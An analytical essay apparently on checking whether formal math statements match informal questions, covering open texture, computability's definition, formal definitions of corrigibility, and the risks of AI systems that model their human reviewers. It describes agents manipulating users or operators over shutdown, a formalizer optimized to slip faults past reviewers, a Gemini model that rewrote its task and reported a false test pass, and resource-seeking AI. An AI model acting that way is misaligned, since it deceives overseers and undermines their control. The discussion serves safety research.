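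Better AI translators only partly solve this problem, because a judge's rejections become less reliable as unfaithful statements become rarer. *Beyond Compilation* gives a formula for the share of a judge's rejections that are real errors. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percent of unfaithful statements and rejects 10 percent of faithful ones. If 30 percent of the statements are unfaithful, 79 percent of the rejections are real errors. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, the share falls to 8 percent, and experts who follow up the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms. Something similar has already happened. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 Lean versions by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a later AI review found real errors in only four of them.

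Adding more reviewers helps little if they all make the same mistake. One statement in *Beyond Compilation* concerns a convergent series of real numbers, and its Lean version uses Mathlib's `HasSum`. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires the series to converge to the same value when its terms are added in any order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to log 2 in the usual order, but rearranging its terms can change the sum, so `HasSum` excludes it. The Lean version therefore covers fewer series than the textbook statement. Both AI judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the Lean version, and only a later check with Lean revealed the mistake.

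## Questions whose askers had no settled meaning

Reviewers often disagree about a formal statement because someone has misread something, but sometimes they disagree because the question never had a definite meaning. The three positions on fidelity don't account for this case, because they all assume that there is an intended question to find.

Some askers had not decided what their question meant, and often had not noticed that there was anything to decide. A current example is the question of what makes an AI corrigible, which means roughly that it accepts correction and shutdown. Ordinary ambiguity is a smaller problem because the asker has a settled meaning. The jeweller who asks about necklaces could say at once whether turning one over makes a different necklace. Erdős may well have had one version of problem 124 in mind when he wrote the two collections dated 1997, though nobody knows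 which.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. A word has open texture if a new case can come up where neither the word's established use nor the facts of the case settle whether it applies. Imocrante and Zanetti's *Why Open Texture?* gives the example of a giant cat, because the definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether such an animal would still be one. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters for fidelity because a lost letter might tell us what somebody meant, but only if they had a settled meaning.

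Waismann thought mathematical terms were closed. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, disagrees, using the history of the word "polyhedron" as an example. Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) reconstructs the conjecture's history as a classroom dialogue. The teacher imagines the surface as thin rubber, removes one face, stretches the rest flat, divides it into triangles and takes these away until one is left. After the face is removed, no step changes V − E + F. Its value is 1 for the last triangle, so putting the face back makes it 2.

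The class then considers a picture frame with mitred corners, which has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. The proof fails because the frame's surface cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed. Some students reply that a frame is not really a polyhedron. Others restrict the theorem to simpler solids, or look for a general theorem that also covers the frame. In Shapiro's view, nothing in earlier usage determined whether a frame was a polyhedron, so mathematicians had to choose.

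Anyone formalizing the conjecture in Euler's day would have had to decide whether their definition of "polyhedron" included the frame. The conjecture is false if it does, and true if the definition excludes the frame and the other awkward solids. Both definitions fit what mathematicians had meant until then. Better definitions came from attempts at proof, because the frame revealed which property of the surface the argument needed. A science-only AI could improve the definition in this way, since doing so requires only the proof and the counterexample.

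Mathematics can also favour one choice without forcing it. Are there as many even numbers as whole numbers? Euclid's principle that the part is smaller than the whole suggests not. But pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches the two collections exactly, which suggests there are. Mathematicians followed Georg Cantor in preferring the pairing. Shapiro notes that a consistent theory can keep Euclid's principle instead, though it is less elegant and needs some rather arbitrary choices. A science-only AI could discover this and recommend Cantor's theory for its elegance, but it would be recommending a new meaning for "as many" rather than reporting the old one.

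### Explication and informal rigour

Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. Shapiro describes an explication as a proposal to use the exact concept for certain purposes, so whoever makes it should state those purposes and show that the new concept serves them. An explication can be useful or useless for its purpose, but it isn't offered as an exact report of what people had meant.

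The logician Georg Kreisel had more faith in the original concepts. In a 1967 paper that Dean and Kurokawa (2021) discuss in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, he defended the "old fashioned" idea that mathematicians find definitions by analysing intuitive notions. His "informal rigour" meant making that analysis as precise as possible, eliminating a notion's doubtful properties, and using its evident ones to decide questions that would otherwise stay open.

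Kreisel's best-known example is logical validity. An argument is valid if its form guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion, whatever its non-logical words refer to. This leaves some things vague, such as how large a collection of objects those words may range over. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version of Kreisel's argument that the vagueness makes no difference for arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some":

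1. If a standard set of proof rules leads from the premises to the conclusion, the argument is valid. Each rule preserves truth, so a chain of them does too.
2. If an argument is valid, no reinterpretation of its words as being about natural numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Some A are B, some B are C, so some A are C" fails this test. Let A be the even numbers, B the multiples of 3 and C the odd numbers.
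3. If an argument has no such counterexample in the natural numbers, the proof rules lead from its premises to its conclusion. This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.
4. The valid arguments are therefore exactly those that the rules can prove, and exactly those without a numerical counterexample.

Philosophers call this a squeezing argument, because the theorem in step 3 shows that two exact concepts cover the same cases, so the informal concept between them must cover those cases too. Chow (2016) points out in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* that the link between the informal concept and the exact ones is not mathematical. A science-only AI could prove step 3, but someone who understands the word "valid" has to accept steps 1 and 2.

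Smith adds that squeezing works only after the concept has been informally clarified. Everyday ideas of validity don't settle whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. Logicians first chose to consider only an argument's form, and to ignore whether its premises are relevant to its conclusion. Kreisel's argument shows that these choices were enough to determine the concept, but not that they were the only reasonable ones.

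### How computability got a definition

Computability is a major success in making an informal idea exact. In the early 1930s, mathematicians had an informal idea of a calculation that a person could carry out with paper and pencil by following exact instructions, without insight. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed two exact versions. One used "λ-definable" functions, whose values come from repeated substitution, and the other used recursive functions, which extend the idea of calculating each value from earlier ones. Alan Turing independently proposed the functions that can be computed by a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they define the same functions.

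The agreement between definitions did not convince everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Kurt Gödel regarded Church's proposal to use λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after seeing Turing's formulation. Turing had analysed how a clerk calculates. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, has finitely many relevant states of mind, and makes simple changes to what is on the paper. Turing argued that a machine could do the work of any such clerk.

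A science-only AI could have proved the definitions equivalent, since the proofs require no knowledge of people. But equivalent definitions can all miss the intended concept. Some writers have taken the equivalence to show that no machine of any kind could compute more than a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is a fallacy, because the definitions were attempts to capture what a person can calculate. The proofs are the same whether the intended concept is what a person can calculate or what any machine can compute, so they cannot show which one the definitions capture.

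Turing's clerk is a very simple model of a person, with limits on attention and memory but no preferences. Turing also showed how to replace the clerk's states of mind with a written note that gives the next step and explains how to write the next note. Such a model might still count as a human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, but it would be useless for manipulating anyone. Developers could give it to a science-only AI as a few axioms. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, describes how Robin Gandy later analysed machines using physical limits instead of the clerk's cognitive ones, and how Wilfried Sieg found axioms that cover both the clerk and machines.

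People still had to recognize the clerk as a fair description of what they meant by calculating. Turing considered all arguments for his thesis to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and Szabó argues that no mathematical proof can decide Church's version of it. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, defends the minority view that an informal proof is possible. He treats the thesis as a claim about which functions are computable, not about what the word "computable" means. Picking out the same functions is a lower standard than having the same meaning, but it is enough when a formal statement only needs to pick out the right functions.

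The informal idea of computability also left some cases open. Some functions have no value for certain inputs. Under the standard definition, a program computes such a function if it gives the value whenever there is one and otherwise gives no output, typically by running forever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue that the program must also register when there is no value. For example, one function equals 1 at n if the nth Turing machine eventually stops, and has no value at n otherwise. A program can run the machine and print 1 if it stops, so the function is computable under the standard definition. It is not computable under Oliver and Smiley's, because the program would also have to recognize every machine that never stops, which no Turing machine can do. Shapiro thinks that the 1930s idea of computability did not determine which definition was correct, and that the standard one proved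 fruitful.

### What it is for an AI to be corrigible

Corrigibility is at an earlier stage. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They list four informal requirements:

- It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
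- It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault.
- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it creates other agents.

They say that a corrigible agent does "at least" these things, and admit that they are "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails".

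Their first attempts at a formal version had problems. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task, and its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 1/2. The agent can trick them into never pressing the button or into always pressing it. Either trick lowers its score for finishing the task by 1 but doesn't change its score for shutting down. If shutting down when asked scores 2, the agent averages 6 by behaving honestly and gets 9 by preventing the press. If shutting down scores 18, it averages 14 by behaving honestly and gets 18 by causing the press. Neither trick improves on honesty if shutting down scores between 8 and 10. If the tricks don't lower the task score, only a shutdown score of exactly 10 removes the incentive for both, because the agent then does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. But such an agent still has no incentive to maintain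 a button that is useful only for shutting it down.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions. The agent always shuts down when asked. It ensures that the user is vigilant, meaning that the user asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. It is also cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the user worse off than a neutral starting point.

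They compare this with shutdown alignment, another way to maintain human control, in which the agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the user, whether or not the user asks it to. They also formalize non-obstruction, which Alex Turner had suggested as the underlying reason for wanting corrigibility. Roughly, an agent is non-obstructive if letting it act would be at least as good for the user as shutting it down, even if the user came to want something else.

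A chatbot can be shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable. Suppose half its users benefit from talking to it and half are harmed. The chatbot manipulates them so that those it harms ask it to stay and those it benefits ask it to leave, then does the opposite of what they ask. It is shutdown aligned because it leaves exactly when it should, but it is not shutdown instructable because it disobeys every request. If the users came to care only about being obeyed, it would never do what they wanted.

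The 2015 requirements settle this case because they forbid manipulation. They are less helpful with an AI that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an AI runs an electricity network, and people gradually lose the ability to run it themselves. Suppose also that the situation before the AI took over scores 0, letting the AI continue scores −1, and shutting it down scores −10. The AI is honest and would obey a request to shut down, but a well-informed operator has no reason to ask.

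| Agent | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive | Meets the 2015 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that manipulates users and does the opposite of what they ask | No | Yes | No | No |
| Honest AI that has made itself indispensable | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| AI that cures cancer but manipulates people into giving it more computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
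| Honest, obedient AI whose careless user never asks it to stop when it should | No | No | No | Apparently yes |

(The cancer example is Carey and Everitt's, and assumes that the AI otherwise meets their three conditions. Non-obstruction here covers every change in the user's wishes and behaviour that leaves a vigilant user vigilant.)

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned. They also prove the converse for agents that are cautious, unsure what the user wants, in control of whether they shut down and not certain to shut down regardless. A squeezing argument that put corrigibility between these two properties would also need two informal steps, that every shutdown-instructable agent is corrigible and that every corrigible agent is shutdown aligned. The last two rows of the table are counterexamples to these steps. The AI that cures cancer is shutdown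 instructable without being corrigible in the 2015 sense, and the AI with the careless user seems to be corrigible without being shutdown aligned.

### Intent and purpose

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) requires an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down. It is unclear whether an AI meets this requirement if people depend on it too heavily to shut it down. One reader may say that it does, because the button works. Another may say that people don't really have an ability if they can't use it without serious harm. Both readings fit the text, and Soares and colleagues said they had not worked out what corrigible behaviour involves. Even perfect knowledge of what they were thinking in 2015 might therefore not provide an answer. If we asked them now, they might be deciding the question for the first time.

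What the askers would have said in 2015, if asked, is arguably still a fact about them, and a good enough model of people could perhaps predict it. If they would all have given the same answer however they were asked, their question had a settled meaning. But if their answers would have depended on which examples they heard first, or on what they thought the definition was for, a prediction would show how people can be led to an answer, not what they had meant.

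The choice of definition depends on its purpose. Carey and Everitt's definition suits an inspector testing a finished product, who may have no access to its motives, because it concerns only behaviour and its consequences. A designer who wants to build an agent that never has a reason to resist needs a definition in terms of incentives, like the formal conditions of Soares and colleagues. A government worried about dependence on AI would insist on caution. For an assistant that works mostly unsupervised, shutdown alignment may matter more, because nobody may be there to press the button.

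The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) lets an agent resist shutdown as long as it shuts down later. That may be acceptable in a paper about extending safety guarantees from one setting to another, but it would be a poor standard for an emergency stop.

Researchers can also settle a meaning gradually through use. The 2015 paper gives five conditions that a utility function must "at least" meet in a simplified shutdown problem, and Nayebi (2026) restates them as a definition of corrigibility. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) had proved guarantees for agents with five ranked goals. One of those goals, limiting the agent's impact, is on neither of the 2015 lists. Shapiro thinks communities resolve open texture this way, by deciding collectively how to go on using a term.

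### Whether a science-only AI could help

One conclusion is that people must decide what such a question means, because the definition has to serve their purposes. The argument for human judges also concludes that people are needed, but it assumes that what the askers meant is a fact about them, which is false here. An excellent model of its users doesn't help an AI find an intention that doesn't exist, and the AI might hide the problem by supplying one. GPT-6 Astra did something similar on FaithAlign, where it usually gave a definite verdict even when missing context made "undecidable" the right answer.

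A science-only AI could also do much of the work that comes before the decision. In Carey and Everitt's theorems, the user's welfare is a variable, U, so a prover can show that one definition implies another, or find numbers, such as −1 and −10, that satisfy one but not the other, without knowing what any real user wants. It could also have found that the simple scoring rule in the 2015 paper rewards manipulation when the score for shutting down is too low or too high. People could then choose between definitions whose consequences they understand.

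These conclusions are compatible, but the AI can do only part of the work. It could generate many variants of a definition, but it would have no way of knowing that people care more about becoming dependent on an AI than about a shutdown that takes a millisecond too long. It also couldn't apply the chosen definition to a real chatbot unless somebody told it what U is. Carey and Everitt point out that if developers knew U, they could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions.

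People may also mistake a theorem about one candidate definition for a theorem about corrigibility itself. *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this* discusses its writer's 2019 proof that a certain agent meets six formal conditions, five of them from Soares and colleagues. A reader objected that the paper used "corrigible" for an agent with a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. The writer broadly agreed. A science-only AI could avoid this confusion by calling its properties "obedient" or "cautious" in their defined senses, and leaving people to decide which combination should be called "corrigible".

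## Whether a checker that reads intent brings back the risks of modelling people

The point of a science-only AI is that it knows little about people. If it has to learn about them to judge whether a formal statement is faithful, it may pose the same risks as a general-purpose system. How serious those risks are depends on what it learns and whether it learns about the people who check its work.

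### Why approval can become weak evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is about audits. In their example, developers ask an AI to design a city's transit system and first test it on invented city data. The argument runs as follows:

1. People inspect the test designs and judge whether they look good. They have no independent way to measure whether the designs are good.
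2. Some bad designs look good, especially to people with limited time and information.
3. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, it cannot aim at looking good. A design that looks good probably does so because it is good.
4. If the AI also has a model of what people approve of, it may find designs that suit the model better than they suit the city.
5. The same approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the AI has a human model.

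They compare this with exams, where a student who scores well after studying the subject probably knows it, but one who studied only past papers may just be good at exams.

The same thing can happen with formal statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI systems each formalize 100 questions for one reviewer, who accepts 90 percent of faithful statements and 20 percent of ordinary misformalizations. Each system's first drafts consist of 60 faithful statements and 40 misformalizations.

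One system has no information about the reviewer and submits its first drafts. The odds that a draft is faithful start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance is 4.5 times as likely for a faithful draft as for a misformalization, so by Bayes' theorem it raises the odds to 6.75, a probability of 87 percent.

Developers trained the other system to win acceptance, and it predicts the reviewer's verdicts perfectly. It rewrites the 38 drafts that the reviewer would reject. Six of these are faithful and only need clearer wording. Of the 32 unfaithful drafts, it repairs eight and gives 24 a kind of fault that this reviewer overlooks.

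| | Ignores the reviewer | Optimized for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful statements submitted | 60 | 68 |
| Faithful statements accepted | 54 | 68 |
| Misformalizations accepted | 8 | 32 |
| Share of accepted statements that are faithful | 87% | 68% |

The optimized system submits faithful statements more often, but the reviewer's approval is no evidence that a given statement is faithful. The reviewer accepts everything the system submits, so the odds that a statement is faithful are 68 to 32 both before and after the review.

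A system's knowledge of its reviewer lowers the share of faithful statements when the system uses it to favour faults that the reviewer misses. If the optimized system had used that knowledge only to discard drafts that the reviewer would reject, and had replaced each with a new draft from the same source, 87 percent of its submissions would have been faithful.

A new reviewer whom the system cannot predict, but who has the same error rates, would make approval informative again. This reviewer would accept about 61 of the 68 faithful statements and six of the 32 misformalizations, so 91 percent of the accepted statements would be faithful. But mathematicians tend to overlook the same things, and if the new reviewer accepted half of the misformalizations, that share would fall to 79 percent.

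Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without a human model does not avoid the problem entirely. When people find a flaw, they change the system and test it again, which favours versions whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between rounds of testing, not while the system searches for an answer.

### Manipulation and bugs

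A system that can predict what a reviewer will overlook can also use that knowledge outside the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant mention breaking into supposedly secure systems, hiding activity and manipulating people outright. In the discussion Rute started about standards for Lean proofs, Timothy Chow describes an AI that has no malicious intent but is good at smooth talking and exploiting subtle bugs. A science-only AI might be just as good at exploiting bugs, but it would know much less about how to persuade people.

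Bugs in the AI are a separate risk. A system built incorrectly still acts on what it knows, but in ways its developers did not intend. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is a goal with its sign reversed. Suppose a formalizer earns points for fidelity and for a reviewer's predicted approval, and a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the fidelity points. The formalizer then looks for the least faithful statement that the reviewer will accept. Without the approval points, the same bug would produce statements so wrong that almost anyone would notice.

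### What an AI loses by not knowing people

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much usefulness. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so selecting the desired behaviour takes a great many bits. A system that has those bits and interprets them correctly already understands people very well, and a system with fewer bits is less useful. Shah thought the argument about audits weakened this reply only slightly.

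Shah also doubted that developers would hold back the most useful systems until somebody had solved the problems with human models. Doing so would require either strong global coordination or a single developer with a very large lead.

Shah allowed a possible exception for tools that work from formal specifications, though he expected their usefulness to be limited. A theorem prover is such a tool, and choosing its specification may take few bits of information. If a question leaves six independent yes-or-no choices open, such as whether 0 counts as a natural number, six bits are enough to pick one of its 64 possible readings. Those six answers reveal very little about the person who gives them. Deciding which questions are worth asking takes far more knowledge of people. Shah's reply is therefore much stronger against a science-only AI that plans its own research than against one that only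 checks statements.

The system still has to interpret the bits correctly. If the person asking about necklaces tests the definition by supplying 13 as the answer for six beads, a system could misread the test and define the answer as 13 for any number of beads.

### The 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah

Scott Garrabrant and Shah discussed the disagreement in February 2021. By then Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. Garrabrant thought researchers who inspect an AI's internals might, with perhaps 20 years of work, learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but saw no hope of telling whether an AI was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. Garrabrant therefore thought a rule against thinking about people at all would be easier to enforce.

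Shah was more optimistic about oversight and preferred to treat human modelling as a matter of degree. He thought that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people provide the feedback. Garrabrant answered that the kind of feedback matters too. Feedback on results may contain almost no information about people, but feedback on how the AI reasons also reflects how people think. Shah accepted this point and said it was new to him. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people by ten for physics (he made up the number) but would make almost no difference for sales or marketing.

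Feedback in formal mathematics varies in how much human opinion it contains. The kernel's check of a proof contains none. A reviewer's yes-or-no judgment of a formal statement contains some, and FaithAlign's phrase-by-phrase labels contain much more, because they show which details the annotators notice.

Withholding feedback on reasoning is also risky, because the AI may reach its answers by methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant considered the two risks different in kind and was unsure which was worse. Shah thought a science-only AI would be safer at somewhat more than human ability, but much more frightening at far greater ability. At that level, it might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever.

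Garrabrant and Shah both thought that a science-only AI was unlikely to work. Garrabrant still wanted people to investigate it, since no other plan seemed likely to succeed either. Shah considered training with human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work and would not have put resources into a science-only AI.

An audience member asked about reasoning that concerns agents in general, since an AI might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and Shah would have excluded it too. Excluding it would affect some of the fidelity checks in earlier sections, because Grice's cooperative writer and an opponent in a contest between rival formalizers are both agents, even if neither is human.

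### Hiding information about people

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people could make an AI more honest. His concern was that an AI meant to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a person would say. Errors in the training data encourage this. If reviewers mislabel five of 100 statements, a checker that always judges fidelity correctly agrees with 95 labels, while one that predicts the reviewers perfectly agrees with all 100, so training favours the second checker. An AI that knew nothing about people would at least have no existing model of them to use for such predictions.

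Christiano nevertheless concluded that hiding information is probably not a good solution. Anything people make reveals something about how they think, so some information will leak. Even if developers hide everything else, the answers used in training may be enough for an AI to infer how people understand the world. He compared the approach to "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working them out. He preferred methods that work even when the AI understands people well, but would reconsider hiding information if other approaches failed.

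A comment on Christiano's post discusses how developers might check that the facts are hidden. They could train a second model to extract them from the AI's internal states, and train the AI until the second model fails. But the second model must not already know the facts, or its success wouldn't show that it got them from the AI. That is hard to arrange for facts about human nature, since nobody can repeat the training in a world where people are different.

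When checking fidelity, developers can at least hide the reviewer's identity from the AI. They can choose a reviewer at random after the AI has submitted its statement, from a group it has never worked with. The AI then cannot exploit that reviewer's personal habits, but it can still exploit mistakes that most mathematicians make.

### Which knowledge is dangerous

A checker that knows only the conventions of mathematical language carries the least risk, because it knows little that it could use to manipulate anyone. It learned from the same kinds of papers as the reviewers and may share the reviewers' mistakes, so its verdicts are not fully independent of theirs. But it does not choose its mistakes to escape their notice.

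Inferring an author's purpose can be more dangerous, even when the author is dead. In his comments on Erdős problem 124, Bloom considered what four expert authors had probably overlooked. An AI that is good at this could use that skill to predict what living experts will overlook. If a living author reviews the formal statement, an AI that models the author is also modelling the reviewer.

Predicting whether a reviewer will approve a formal statement exposes people to all the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. A checker does not need this prediction to judge fidelity, because the reviewer's approval is not part of what the question means. Such predictions could have one good use, directing a second reviewer to the clauses that the first probably misread, but developers would have to keep that tool away from any system that writes statements.

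Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether to use human models, because a project should either use them very well or avoid them completely. If several systems share the work, developers can decide separately for each one.

### Dividing the work

In the strictest arrangement, people write the formal statements and a science-only AI proves or disproves them. The AI receives only the statement and its definition chain, which contain a little information about the people who wrote them. It returns a proof or disproof for the kernel to check.

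Some people already limit AI's control over formal statements. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post about how machine-checked proofs can mislead, writes top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are the commenter's own and "hopefully random" rather than the result of manipulation. In the benchmark *lean eval*, solvers put their proofs in separate files and leave the statement file unchanged. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends checking all of them with comparator, which uses a trusted statement file.

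A prover that does not write the statement cannot hide a fault where reviewers are unlikely to look. It can still benefit from accidental faults, because they often make a problem easier, as they did for Aletheia. It could also influence the final wording by choosing which faults to report. For example, if it reports that a statement fails at n = 0, somebody will probably change the statement.

Sometimes nobody has written a statement in advance. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, expected this to happen often and discussed extracting the statement from the finished code. Henrik Böving, who was developing comparator, called generating the trusted file from an untrusted source such as an AI "an easy trap". Rute also suggested that, if the theorem is easy enough to state, somebody could restate it independently and use the existing proof to prove the new version. If that works, the AI's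 wording of the theorem no longer matters.

Another arrangement adds a separate AI checker that compares the informal question with the formal statement and reports mismatches to a person. The prover never sees these reports, so it does not gain the checker's knowledge of language and people. The checker may well be a general-purpose model, since those are the systems that read mathematical language well today, but developers can restrict what it reports. If each report can only name one of 30 clauses and one of four kinds of fault, there are 120 possible reports, so each carries about seven bits of information, which is too little for a persuasive explanation.

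A reader that can only object cannot argue for a bad statement, but it can fail to object to one, and reviewers may start to treat a lack of objections as approval. The separation between reader and prover also fails if developers let the prover write statements and reward it for avoiding objections, because the prover would then learn what the reader misses. Since the reader learned from human writing, this could give the prover an indirect model of people.

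The most convenient arrangement is to have one system read the question, formalize it, prove the formal statement and explain the result. That system can learn both what reviewers accept and which statements are easy to prove. If it is rewarded for each accepted proof, the reward favours choosing statements that are easy to prove and look right to reviewers.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives a small example of a system changing its own task. An early version of Gemini, asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. This may have been an ordinary mistake, but anyone who read only the report would have thought the original program worked.

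Separating proving from reading intent makes repairs slower. A single system that discovers a missing condition during a failed proof can add it immediately. A science-only prover has to return the counterexample and wait for a person to decide what to change, perhaps with help from the checker that reads intent.
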